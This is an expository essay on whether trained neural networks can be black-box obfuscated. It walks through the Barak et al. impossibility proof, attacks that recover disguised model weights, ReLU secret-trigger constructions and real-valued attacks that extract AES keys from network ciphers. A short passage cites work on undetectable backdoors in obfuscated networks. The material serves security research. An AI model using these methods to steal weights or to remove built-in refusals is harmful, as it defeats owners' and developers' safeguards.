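# Can trained neural networks contain the functions that defeat black-box obfuscation?

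## Black-box obfuscation, neural networks and the question about training

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still does the same job but its code no longer shows how. Programmers do this informally, by renaming variables or making the order of the steps hard to follow. Cryptographers study a much stricter version, black-box obfuscation, in which a person who has the rewritten code can learn only what they could have learned by running it. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method achieves this for every program.

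A neural network is a program made up of a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic operations and a long list of numbers, the weights, used in those operations. Networks can carry out any computation of bounded size, so no method can black-box obfuscate every network. But the networks people use come from training on data, and they may form a much narrower collection. It is an open question whether that collection contains the functions that defeat obfuscation.

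### Why an owner would hand out weights that nobody can read

According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on guarding weights in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), building a leading model takes months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing, and a competitor who steals the weights can serve the model at almost no extra cost. The simplest protection is to keep the weights on the owner's servers and sell only the model's answers.

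Some customers cannot work that way. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a blog post of September 2026, describes a company that wants to run a model over sensitive internal records without letting them leave its own machines, while the provider wants only approved software to be able to use the weights. Phones and laptops raise the same problem. Whoever controls the device can inspect the code, the weights and every intermediate value, as *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. The weights can be stolen, and they can also reveal some of the training data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) lists this leakage among the reasons for obfuscating networks. A developer who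 publishes weights openly also can no longer enforce safety limits on their use, as *OML* (2024) notes of today's open models.

Black-box obfuscation would prevent people from separating a network into its working parts, though a copy of the obfuscated network would still run as well as the original. An owner could build in a refusal to answer certain requests, or a hidden mark that identifies the buyer, and then obfuscate the whole network so that nobody could find the added part and remove it.

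Model owners rely on hardware and on improvised ways of disguising the weights. Google offers its Gemini models on certified machines in the customer's building, inside isolated virtual machines that shut down if they lose contact with Google's checking service for more than 30 minutes. Smaller devices have secure enclaves, walled-off parts of a processor that the device's owner cannot look into, but these are too slow and have too little memory to run a language model alone. Designers therefore keep the light computations inside the enclave and pass the heavy matrix multiplications to the ordinary GPU, with the weights disguised. If W is a weight matrix and R is a random matrix of the same size, the enclave can release W + R, let the GPU multiply the input X by it, and subtract XR from the result. This hides W well, but computing XR takes the enclave as much computation as computing XW directly,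 so it saves no work.

Published schemes use disguises that take less computation, such as shuffling or rescaling the columns of W, or adding a matrix that has low rank or few nonzero entries. Zhou and colleagues showed that combinations of these leave the directions of the columns largely unchanged. Owners often start from a public model and adjust it, so an attacker can compare the disguised columns with the public ones and build a copy that performs nearly as well as the original. The attack worked against several schemes from leading conferences, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their own repair is universally secure. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* reports that an attacker can also extract the parameters from TaylorMLP, a method for releasing weights in altered form that had only informal guarantees. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses for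 models on mobile devices, gives a general reason for such failures. However a designer scatters or masks the pieces of a model, they must recombine into the original function whenever the model runs, and an attacker can watch that happen.

### What an obfuscator must do

Theorists start by defining exactly what the attacker must not gain, usually for circuits. A circuit is a fixed set of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT), wired together without loops, that turns a fixed number of input bits into a fixed number of output bits. |C| denotes the size of a circuit C.

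An obfuscator O is an algorithm, possibly a randomized one, that takes a circuit C and outputs a new circuit O(C). In the full version of their paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) set three requirements:

1. **Same function.** O(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
2. **At most polynomial growth.** There is a fixed polynomial p such that |O(C)| ≤ p(|C|) for every C. The new circuit may be, say, the square of the old one in size. Without a limit of this kind the obfuscator could simply print the full table of inputs and outputs, which hides everything about the code but is exponentially long.
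3. **Virtual black-box (VBB) property.** Whatever an attacker can efficiently compute from O(C), someone can also efficiently compute from query access to C, which means submitting inputs and seeing outputs without ever seeing the code.

The formal version of the third requirement pits two algorithms against each other. The attacker A receives the obfuscated code. The simulator S has query access only, and must do about as well. For every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S and a negligible function α such that, for every circuit C,

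| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1] | ≤ α(|C|)

The superscript in S^C means that S can query C. The input 1^|C| is a string of |C| ones, which gives S the circuit's size and lets it run in time polynomial in that size. "Efficient" means running in polynomial time, and a negligible function is one that eventually falls below 1/q for every polynomial q. The probabilities are taken over the algorithms' random choices.

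Both algorithms output a single bit, so the attacker is trying to answer a yes-or-no question about the circuit. The definition protects only the answers that no efficient querying would reveal. For example, the question might be whether a network that scores loan applications treats one applicant differently from a near-identical one. Anyone with query access can submit both applications and compare the scores, so the definition is not meant to protect that answer.

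Barak and colleagues deliberately chose the weakest definition, in which the attacker outputs only one bit. If the attacker could output anything, it could output O(C) itself, a working copy of the program, and no simulator could match that for a function that is hard to learn from queries. A stronger definition would therefore fail trivially. Surprisingly, they showed in 2001 that the one-bit version fails too.

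The impossibility result for black-box obfuscation does not rule out a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. This standard requires only that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function. Cryptographers can build it under assumptions they consider natural, and Kalavasis and colleagues showed that it extends to neural networks. But it does not guarantee in general that a given secret in the code stays hidden, which is what an owner of weights would most want.

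### Functions that are easy to run and hard to learn

The VBB property fails only if a function's code reveals more than queries to the function do. If an efficient algorithm with query access can write code that agrees with the function on every input, the function is exactly learnable from queries. Barak and colleagues note that a class of such functions is trivially obfuscatable. The learner's output can serve as the obfuscated program because the learner never saw the original code. Functions that defeat VBB obfuscation must therefore be quick to compute with a short program but hard to learn from queries.

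The functions that defeat black-box obfuscation come from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since recovering the primes from the product appears to be hard. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on them.

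Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a family of pseudorandom functions, one for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute its function quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that submits inputs and reads outputs can tell the function from a table filled in at random. A key of a few hundred bits fixes the outputs for more inputs than anyone could list, yet seeing some of those outputs doesn't help an efficient algorithm predict the others.

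A pseudorandom function alone is not a counterexample to obfuscation, because its code might hide the key. The impossibility proof therefore has to construct functions whose secret can be recovered from any code that computes them, however scrambled.

### Networks and how training sets their weights

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A person can pick the weights by hand to make units act as logic gates. For inputs x and y that are 0 or 1, max(0, x + y − 1) computes AND, 1 − x computes NOT, and 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) computes OR.

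*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) turns this observation into a general procedure that replaces each gate of a circuit with a small ReLU network and keeps the wiring. The resulting network computes the circuit exactly on a digital computer, and its number of units grows in proportion to the number of gates. For instance, an AND on two strings of B bits takes one layer of B units. Every function on B bits has some ReLU network, but for a typical function the construction needs on the order of 2^B weights, which is impractical for large B. The functions that defeat obfuscation have small circuits, so they also have small networks.

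People rarely set a neural network's weights by hand. In gradient training, a developer chooses an architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), fills in random starting weights, and runs the network on a batch of examples. A number called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The training program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves all the weights a small step the opposite way. It repeats this with further batches, often for a very large number of steps. The developer controls the architecture, the starting point and the data, but training determines the final weights. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, Kalavasis and colleagues treat training as a distribution over networks, from which each run draws one.

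### The argument in premises

With these notions the case for hope, and its weak point, fit into five lines.

1. Some circuits cannot be obfuscated under the VBB standard.
2. Neural networks can represent all circuits of bounded size, at comparable size.
3. So no VBB obfuscator works for all neural networks.
4. Networks that come out of gradient training on natural data (data collected for an ordinary task, with no aim of planting a chosen function) are only some of all neural networks.
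5. So the conclusion in line 3 may not reach them.

Line 1 is the theorem of Barak and colleagues, and line 2 follows from the gate-by-gate construction. Together they imply line 3. If someone had an obfuscator for all networks, they could convert any circuit into a network that takes bits as input, obfuscate the network, and run the result as a circuit on a digital computer. This would give them an obfuscator for all circuits, which line 1 rules out.

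The dispute is over the step from line 4 to line 5, and over how strong a possibility the word "may" expresses. An impossibility result for a class of functions may not hold for a smaller class within it, but the smaller class can also contain the functions that prove the result. Barak and colleagues called their own counterexample "somewhat contrived" and asked whether obfuscation might be possible for some restricted class that still includes useful programs. They also warned against looking for such a class by limiting computational power alone. Under widely believed assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, their counterexample is in TC0, the class of functions that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute (a threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1). Considering only trained networks is attractive because it restricts the class by how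 the networks were produced, not by their computational power.

It rests on the difference between representing a function and learning it by training. Parity is the textbook example. A parity function takes n input bits and outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1. A network of size proportional to n can compute this perfectly. Yet gradient descent cannot learn the class of all such functions in polynomially many steps, at least in the usual theoretical model, where each step uses only limited-precision averages over the data. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a constraint on any explanation of why deep learning works. Practical tasks must have some property that worst-case functions like parity lack. Nobody has yet identified that property satisfactorily, so it is hard to say which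 other functions it excludes.

The gap also appears with ordinary algorithms. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) analytically derived weights that make a type of network designed for graphs run standard search procedures exactly, then compared these networks with ones trained on examples. Training did better on breadth-first search, which can explore many nodes at once, than on depth-first search, which follows one path at a time, even after they ruled out differences in the length and complexity of the examples. They propose, as a preliminary hypothesis, that gradient training best learns shallow, parallel algorithms. But the counterexample fits inside TC0, which is about as shallow and parallel as computation gets, so if training does exclude such functions, a preference for shallow algorithms is probably not the reason.

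Several kinds of evidence bear on the disputed step. Proofs establish which functions defeat obfuscation and how small their circuits can be. Networks built by hand show that weights can encode those functions, but not whether training would ever produce such weights. Learning theory sets limits on what gradient methods can learn, mostly for worst-case functions and idealized versions of training. An experiment can show that a trained network has acquired part of the counterexample, such as a secret answer that appears only on a secret input, but if the experiment fails, a different architecture or a longer run might still have succeeded. Model extraction, the reconstruction of a network from query access, could instead show that a class of networks leaves an obfuscator nothing to hide, because anyone can reconstruct those networks exactly from their answers. Finally, language models already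 in use can follow programs that a user types in, and some contain text that their developers would prefer to keep private.

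## The proof that some functions cannot be obfuscated

Someone who holds a program's code can pass it to another program as input, but someone with only query access cannot. Barak and colleagues built their impossibility proof on this difference. They start with two programs that share a secret, merge them into one, and then adapt the result to circuits, which takes most of the effort.

### Two programs that share a secret

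The proof uses two random strings, α and β, of k bits each. The first program, C, returns β when its input is α, and k zeros on every other input. This is a secret-trigger function (cryptographers call it a point function with output). The second program, D, takes the code of a program P as input, runs P on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker has obfuscated versions of both programs. Without reading the code, the attacker runs the obfuscated D on the obfuscated C and reports the output. Obfuscation must preserve what each program computes, so the obfuscated C still maps α to β, and the output is always 1.

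An answer that is always 1 reveals nothing, since a simulator could print 1 without making a query. Barak and colleagues therefore compare C with a program Z that returns zeros on every input, including α. If the attacker is given an obfuscated Z instead of C, it outputs 0 unless β is all zeros, which has probability 2^−k. The attacker's one-bit output therefore distinguishes C from Z almost perfectly.

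A querier would have to distinguish them using only the answers. C returns something other than zeros only on input α, and D returns 1 only if the submitted program maps α to β. Each submitted program can test only one guess at β, because it returns just one string when it runs on α. Each query to either program therefore has at most a 2^−k chance of producing a nonzero answer, and q queries have at most a q/2^k chance. With k = 128 and 2^40 queries (about a trillion), that is 2^−88, or roughly 3 chances in 10^27.

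The VBB standard requires a simulator that outputs 1 almost always when it queries C and almost never when it queries Z. But the answers it receives are identical in the two cases except with probability 2^−88, so no such simulator exists, and no obfuscator can protect this pair of programs.

D may also be given a program that never stops, so Barak and colleagues make D stop after a fixed polynomial number of steps. C is fast and an obfuscator is allowed to slow it down only polynomially, so they can set the limit high enough for the obfuscated C to finish.

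### Joining the two programs

The VBB definition covers one program at a time, so Barak and colleagues join C and D into a single program F with one extra input bit, a selector. F(0, x) is C(x) and F(1, x) is D(x). Query access to F gives exactly the same information as query access to C and D separately. An attacker who holds the obfuscated F makes two copies, fixes the selector at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and runs the second copy on the first. The comparison program G joins Z and D in the same way.

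This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions, but it does not work for circuits, which have a fixed number of inputs, as most neural networks do.

D has to take C's code as its input, but a circuit is larger than its own input. If D accepts 10,000 bits, the joined circuit F has more than 10,000 parts, and so does its obfuscated version. Fixing the selector at 0 in the obfuscated F yields a circuit that computes C, but this circuit is still about as large as the obfuscated F, so its description does not fit into D's input. Giving D a wider input makes F larger too, so the description still does not fit. The problem was milder when C and D were separate circuits, because the designer could work out how large the obfuscated C might become and build D with an input wide enough to hold it.

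### Testing a circuit one gate at a time

Barak and colleagues get around this by changing D so that an attacker can feed it a circuit one gate at a time. For each gate, D works out the value that gate would have if the circuit ran on α. D encrypts every value it returns, because otherwise a querier could ask for the gate "first bit AND first bit", read off the first bit of α, and do the same for the other bits.

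The encryption can use a secret key K, stored in D, for a pseudorandom function f that outputs one bit. To encrypt a bit b, D picks a random string r and returns the pair (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b), where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Anyone with K can recompute f_K(r) and recover b. To anyone without K, an encrypted 0 looks the same as an encrypted 1, and two encryptions of the same bit look unrelated.

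The new D has three parts, joined by selector bits:

- **E** hands out the secret input in encrypted form. Given a position i, it returns an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
- **Hom** computes gates. Given two encrypted bits and the truth table of an operation such as AND, it decrypts the two bits, applies the operation, and returns the result freshly encrypted. (The name is short for homomorphic encryption, which means computing on encrypted data.)
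- **B** checks the final result. Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them, returns α if they spell out β, and otherwise returns zeros.

None of these parts takes a whole circuit as input. If K and r have 128 bits each, an encrypted bit is 129 bits long. Hom then needs 129 + 129 + 4 = 262 input bits, including 4 for the truth table, and B needs 128 × 129 = 16,512. These input sizes stay the same however large the obfuscator makes C.

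D holds the key and does the decrypting itself, so a pseudorandom function is enough for the proof, and one can be built from any one-way function. The proof does not require encryption that lets outsiders compute on encrypted data unaided. Building such encryption was a long-standing open problem when Barak and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper.

A case small enough to do by hand has k = 3, α = 101 and β = 011. Call the input bits x1, x2 and x3. The following circuit computes C with three gates:

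- g1 = x1 AND (NOT x2)
- g2 = g1 AND x3
- g3 = g2 XOR g2, which is always 0

Its three output bits are g3, g2, g2. The gate g2 equals 1 only on input 101, so the circuit returns 011 there and 000 everywhere else. An attacker who has this circuit, and can run D, makes seven queries:

| Query | Part of D | What the attacker submits | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | position 1 | encryption of 1 |
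| 2 | E | position 2 | encryption of 0 |
| 3 | E | position 3 | encryption of 1 |
| 4 | Hom | answers 1 and 2, with the table for g1 | encryption of 1 |
| 5 | Hom | answers 4 and 3, with the table for AND | encryption of 1 |
| 6 | Hom | answer 5 twice, with the table for XOR | encryption of 0 |
| 7 | B | answers 6, 5 and 5 | 101, unencrypted |

The attacker cannot read any of the first six answers. It only needs to copy the circuit's wiring by sending the right encrypted bits to Hom in the right order. The last three encrypted bits it submits decrypt to 0, 1 and 1, which is β, so B returns α.

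A person could find α in this circuit by looking at it, but the method also works on a circuit that nobody can understand, because it doesn't depend on what the gates are for. The attacker needs k queries to E, one to Hom for each gate, and one to B, and it runs them all on its own copy. If an obfuscator replaced the three gates with 5,000 that computed the same function, the attacker would need 3 + 5,000 + 1 = 5,004 queries, since k = 3 here. With k = 128 and an obfuscated circuit of a million gates, it would need 1,000,129.

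To turn this into a yes-or-no answer, the attacker runs the C part on B's output and outputs 1 if the result is not all zeros. If the code came from C joined to D, B returned α, so the C part returns β and the attacker outputs 1, except in the rare case that β is all zeros. If the code came from Z joined to D, the attacker always outputs 0, because Z returns all zeros on every input.

### Why the same queries do not help an outsider

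An outsider with query access can also use E, Hom and B as often as it likes, and can have Hom evaluate any circuit it writes on the encrypted α. But it sees only encrypted results. B returns α only when given an encryption of β, and C returns β only on input α, so the outsider needs each string to get the other. Someone with C's code can use Hom to run C's gates on the encrypted α, which produces an encrypted β without anyone having to know either string.

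Barak and colleagues prove that an efficient querier cannot find α by changing D in steps and showing that the querier would not notice each change. They first substitute truly random strings for the ones D uses in its encryptions, which it generates by applying a second pseudorandom function to the query so that the same query always gets the same answer. Next they remove B. The querier would not notice because nothing E or Hom returns depends on β, so it has only an exponentially small chance of submitting an encryption of β. Then they replace the encrypted bits of α with encrypted zeros. After that, nothing the querier receives depends on α, so it can only guess α, with a 2^−k chance of being right.

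Replacing the encrypted bits of α is the delicate step because Hom applies the secret key to encrypted bits that the querier chooses, which could leak information with some encryption schemes. Barak and colleagues replace Hom's answers one by one with encryptions of 0. A querier that noticed any single replacement could be used to break the encryption scheme under a standard definition of security, in which an attacker may have encrypted messages of its choice decrypted before it sees the one it must decrypt. The simple scheme above is secure under that definition.

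It follows that if one-way functions exist, no VBB obfuscator for all circuits exists. For obfuscators that run in polynomial time, the assumption is unnecessary, because Barak and colleagues show that such an obfuscator would supply a one-way function. Their construction obfuscates a secret-trigger function whose secret value is a single bit b, using random choices r. A querier cannot guess b noticeably better than by tossing a coin, so under the VBB property someone with the obfuscated code cannot either. But the code determines b, so anyone who could work back from the code to α, b and r would learn b. The map from (α, b, r) to the obfuscated code is therefore easy to compute and hard to invert. Since an efficient VBB obfuscator would imply the one-way functions that rule it out, none can exist.

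### Functions that give up their entire source code

So far the attacker learns whether a program contains C or Z. Barak and colleagues strengthen this by constructing functions for which any working code, however scrambled, gives away the original circuit in full. They define an unobfuscatable family of circuits by three conditions:

1. **Efficient computability.** Every circuit in the family has size polynomial in k, and there is a fast way to draw one at random.
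2. **Unlearnability.** Each circuit has a secret, computable from its code, that looks random to anyone with query access. No efficient algorithm that queries a randomly drawn circuit can tell its secret from an unrelated random string, except with negligible advantage.
3. **Reverse-engineerability.** A single efficient algorithm takes any circuit that computes the same function as a member of the family and outputs that member, exactly as its designer wrote it.

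If one-way functions exist, so does a family of this kind. Each member joins C, the new D, and a third circuit. The third circuit is another secret-trigger function with the same trigger α, but on α it outputs the complete description of D and a random string γ, the secret of the second condition. An attacker with any equivalent code uses the gate-by-gate method to get α, then runs the first circuit on α to get β and the third to get D and γ, and writes out the original. This takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of the code the attacker started with. A querier who never finds α sees only zeros from the first and third circuits and learns nothing about γ.

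This is why B returns α itself. In the 2001 version, B returned only a 1 when the encrypted bits matched β. That was enough to tell C from Z, and so to rule out obfuscation, but not enough to rebuild the circuit.

An obfuscator would fail on this family even with unlimited computing time, as long as the code it produced stayed within the polynomial size limit. It would still fail if it had to hide only one bit, such as the first bit of γ, and its designer knew in advance which bit the attacker wants and exactly how the attack works. It could not protect even a non-negligible fraction of the family, because the recovery algorithm succeeds on every member.

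However, the attack works only on a program that contains both a secret-trigger function and a D built around the same α and β. Finding a hidden trigger in a trained network would therefore not be enough to show that the network defeats obfuscation.

A function can be useful and still be impossible to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues show this with digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret signing key mark a message so that others can check who sent it. They combine any secure signature scheme with a random member U of the unobfuscatable family, which has a secret γ. The new scheme signs a message m with three items: the ordinary signature, the value U(m), and the signing key XORed with γ. Whoever checks the signature ignores the last two. Someone who collects signatures sees only U's outputs and a key masked by a string that looks random, so the scheme remains secure by the usual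 definition. But any program that produces these signatures contains working code for U. Anyone who has the program can extract that code, use it to recover γ, and unmask the signing key.

Barak and colleagues build unobfuscatable versions of private-key encryption, message authentication and pseudorandom functions. A neural network that performs an ordinary task well could in principle contain an unobfuscatable function in the same way, so performing the task well does not exempt it from the theorem.

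### What the attacker must be able to see

In the gate-by-gate attack, the attacker only runs D but must see every gate of C. If C included a component that nobody could look inside, the attacker would not know which operations to send to Hom. Barak and colleagues made this precise by describing a hypothetical setting in which all programs can call a certain shared function without seeing any code for it, and in which efficient circuit obfuscators exist.

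Real hardware can play a similar role. Canetti, Kalai and Paneth (2015), in *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles*, cite earlier constructions that achieve VBB obfuscation by running part of the computation inside perfectly secure hardware. They prove that a much less structured tool, a random oracle (a public function with random outputs that everyone can query), is not enough, provided that trapdoor permutations (one-way functions that shuffle their inputs and are easy to invert with a secret key) exist. The secure enclaves that some model owners use therefore fall outside the impossibility theorem if they are as secure as the theory assumes, but a network whose owner releases all the weights has no such protected part.

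### Obfuscated code that makes mistakes

The argument so far assumes that the obfuscated code computes exactly the same function as the original. Owners of neural networks would probably accept an approximation, since they already tolerate small changes in a network's output when they compress it. So it matters whether an obfuscator could succeed if the code it produces were allowed to get a few answers wrong.

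Code that is wrong on only "a few" inputs can still be useless. For example, without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input that a signature-checking program accepts, so a program that rejects everything would seem to agree with it on every input anyone tried, but would be useless as a replacement. Barak and colleagues therefore require the obfuscated code to be reliable on each input separately. For every input x, the probability, over the obfuscator's random choices, that the code is wrong on x must be at most some small ε.

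Even this small allowance defeats the attack described above. The attacker's queries to Hom depend on how the gates of C are arranged. An obfuscator could choose at random among exponentially many circuits that all compute C, work out which queries the attacker would make for that circuit, and corrupt D's answer to one of them. The output on any particular input would be wrong only very rarely, because a different choice of circuit would corrupt the answer on a different input, but the attacker would get a wrong answer every time.

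The attacker can prevent this by making its queries unpredictable. Each time it queries Hom on two encrypted bits, it should use fresh random encryptions of those bits. The obfuscator can then target only the two underlying bits and the choice of operation, which allow 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations. The chance of a wrong answer, averaged equally over these combinations, is at most ε, so even if the arrangement of gates leads to the worst one, the chance is at most 64ε.

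To make this possible, Barak and colleagues give Hom an additional input, a string that the attacker picks at random. Hom passes this string through a special pseudorandom function and uses the output as the randomness for the encryption. If Hom used the string directly, an outsider could choose it to break the encryption. The function's output is random when the string is random, but an outsider who picks the string deliberately cannot control the output. With this change the attacker again recovers the full original circuit, with probability at least 1 − ε·p(k) for some polynomial p.

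The amount of error the theorem covers depends on the size of the circuit. If the C part has a million gates and ε is 10^−10, wrong answers from Hom cause failure with probability at most 64 × 10^6 × 10^−10, or 0.64%. If ε is 10^−6, the bound is 64, which is more than 1 and so guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore rules out obfuscated code that is almost never wrong on any input, but by itself it does not rule out obfuscated code with the error rates common in machine learning.

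A weaker and more familiar standard of accuracy requires the code to agree with the original only on most inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, such as uniformly random strings. Barak and colleagues left open whether obfuscation is possible under this standard. Their family of functions does not settle the question, because an obfuscator could replace C with Z, which gives the wrong answer on only one input out of 2^k. The new code would agree with the original almost everywhere, and the attacker could not find β in the C part.

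Bitansky and Paneth (2013), in *On the impossibility of approximate obfuscation and applications to resettable cryptography*, settled the case of uniformly random inputs by proving that, if trapdoor permutations exist, some families of functions have a secret key that an attacker can recover from any code that agrees with the function on slightly more than half of all inputs. Assuming only that one-way functions exist, they also ruled out obfuscated code that gives no output on almost every input but is always correct when it gives one.

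## Building the counterexample out of neurons

The functions in the impossibility proof are circuits of logic gates acting on bits, while a neural network multiplies and adds real numbers. The impossibility extends to the class of all networks only if some networks, like these functions, reveal a secret through any working code but not through queries. The functions are easy to write as weights, but the network needs a few extra layers to keep the secret from someone who submits numbers other than 0 and 1.

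### Gates and the secret trigger as ReLU units

Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z). As before, NOT x is 1 − x, and AND and OR take one unit each. XOR takes two. Substituting the four possible inputs confirms that the formulas are exact:

| Gate | Formula | x,y = 0,0 | 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

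Each gate outputs exactly 0 or 1, so its output can feed the next gate without errors accumulating. These gates are enough to build all three parts of the program D (E, Hom and B).

The secret-trigger function C, which returns β on input α and zeros elsewhere, needs only one hidden unit. Add the inputs at the positions where α has a 1, subtract the inputs where α has a 0, subtract one less than the number of ones in α, and apply ReLU. If α has w ones, the unit computes

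h(x) = ReLU( Σ_{i: α_i = 1} x_i − Σ_{i: α_i = 0} x_i − (w − 1) )

On input α, the total inside the ReLU is w − 0 − (w − 1) = 1, so h is 1. Each bit that differs from α lowers the total by 1, so h is 0 on every other string of bits. The output layer multiplies h by each bit of β. For the earlier example with α = 101 and β = 011, h is ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1), and the three outputs are 0, h and h.

In the conference talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir, Gerault and colleagues call such a unit a corner function. The k-bit strings are the corners of a k-dimensional cube, and the unit is nonzero at only one of them. A sum of corner functions can compute any function of a few bits, with one unit for each input where the function equals 1.

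Anyone can read α from the weights of h, since the positive weights mark its ones. The counterexample still works, because the obfuscator is supposed to hide α. The gate-by-gate attack also works on networks. On a digital computer, an obfuscated network is a sequence of operations on bits, so the attacker can break each addition and multiplication into gates and send those gates to Hom.

Theorists often treat a network as working on exact real numbers instead. Kalavasis and colleagues convert such a network into a polynomial-size circuit by cutting each input off after b binary digits. The circuit's output is within L/2^b of the network's, where L limits how fast the network's output can change with its inputs. With L = 100 and b = 20, the error is below 0.0001, small enough to round away when the right answer is 0 or 1.

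### Real-valued inputs can leak the secret

A querier who can submit any real numbers to the one-unit trigger can learn all of α, and β too, with one query per position. Each query starts with 0.5 in every position, which makes the total inside the ReLU 1 − k/2, and then adds k to a single position. If α has a 1 there, the total rises to 1 + k/2 and the network returns (1 + k/2)β. If α has a 0 there, the total falls to 1 − 3k/2 and the network returns zeros. With k = 128 this takes 128 queries, while a querier limited to bits would need about 2^127 on average.

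Such a network does not defeat obfuscation, because a simulator can find the secret as easily as an attacker who holds the code. To prevent this, the network has to clean up its inputs before using them.

For the trigger alone, it is enough to clamp each input x to the range from 0 to 1 by replacing it with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The total inside the trigger's ReLU then equals 1 minus the sum of the distances between the input and α at each position. The output is nonzero only if that sum is below 1, and no point is that close to more than two bit strings. Each query therefore tests at most two guesses at α, only one more than a query in bits.

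The program D also contains a secret key, which limiting the range does not protect. In a paper with the same title as the talk, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) built the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher, as a ReLU network and broke it with real-valued inputs. AES begins by XORing each input bit with a key bit. If the key bit is 0, nudging the input slightly above 0 has the same effect on the XOR as nudging it slightly below. If the key bit is 1, the two nudges have opposite effects, and the difference usually shows in the encrypted output. The number of queries grows linearly with the key's length, and the attack succeeded in every test on full AES with a 128-bit key.

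Forcing the inputs to stay between 0 and 1 stops nudges below 0, but Shamir and colleagues describe an attack that still works against the S-box, a fixed table that replaces 8 bits with 8 others. Small nudges to the input leave the S-box's output unchanged only if that output is eight zeros, which happens for exactly one input byte. An attacker who finds a message with this property can work out the matching 8 key bits, and repeating this for all 16 S-boxes in the first round gives the whole key.

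The repair has two parts. A steeper step function, 3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)), turns everything below 1/3 into 0 and everything above 2/3 into 1. For inputs in between, a second set of units forces all the outputs to zero. The querier could then have worked out the answer to any real-valued query from a query in bits, so real numbers give no advantage. The repair adds a constant number of layers, and the number of extra units grows only linearly with the number of inputs and outputs.

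The proof of this assumes exact real arithmetic, which no computer performs. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, recovered the first-round key of the repaired network with 128 queries, using an input value that the step function fails to round to a bit. They found such a value in all four common number formats they tried, from 16 to 64 bits. Clamping the inputs to between 0 and 1 before the step function blocks this attack, but nobody has yet proved the whole construction secure in finite precision. This gap matters less for the impossibility theorem than for deploying the cipher, because the theorem needs only one secure way to write the functions as a network, and restricting queries to bits already gives one.

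Researchers who study how hard networks are to learn met the same problem and solved it in nearly the same way. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, start from a function f on bits that is hard to learn and refine an earlier technique for turning it into a function F on real numbers. In the earlier form,

F(z) = ReLU( f(s(z)) − bad(z) )

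Here s is a continuous approximation to rounding, and bad(z) is large whenever some coordinate of z is too close to the threshold to round reliably. F therefore either gives f's value at the rounded input or drops towards zero, and anyone who can query f on bits can compute F. Chen and colleagues used this technique to prove that no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks of polynomial size and some constant depth, even approximately and even if it can query the network at any real-valued point. The proof assumes that one of two standard cryptographic problems is hard.

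Language models avoid the difficulty because their inputs are discrete. A user can submit only tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Kalavasis and colleagues represent each token as a row of zeros with a single 1 and convert the model directly into a circuit. Someone who holds the weights can bypass the tokens and feed in arbitrary numbers, but that person already has the code. An image classifier is less protected. Its pixel values are also discrete, but many of the 256 brightness levels lie between the two that stand for 0 and 1, so a trigger in such a network would need the rounding layers.

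### How many weights the keyed part needs

Each trigger function uses one hidden unit, so almost all of the counterexample's size comes from the pseudorandom function that D uses to encrypt and decrypt. AES can serve as this function because cryptographers treat it as pseudorandom in practice, although its key length is fixed and the theorem requires a growing family of functions.

Shamir and colleagues count 1,024 ReLU units for an S-box (128 corner functions for each of 8 output bits) and 2 for an XOR. AES with a 128-bit key runs for ten rounds, with 16 S-boxes in each. Nine of the rounds also have a mixing step, which multiplies bytes by 2 and by 3 in a special arithmetic and XORs the results. If each multiplication is a table of the same size as the S-box, the total comes to under half a million units:

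| Part of AES | Number | ReLU units each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-boxes | 160 | 1,024 | 163,840 |
| Multiplications by 2 or 3 | 288 | 1,024 | 294,912 |
| XORs of two bits | 4,864 | 2 | 9,728 |
| Whole cipher | | | 468,480 |

A table unit has eight input weights, a constant and one output weight, so the cipher has about 4.6 million nonzero weights.

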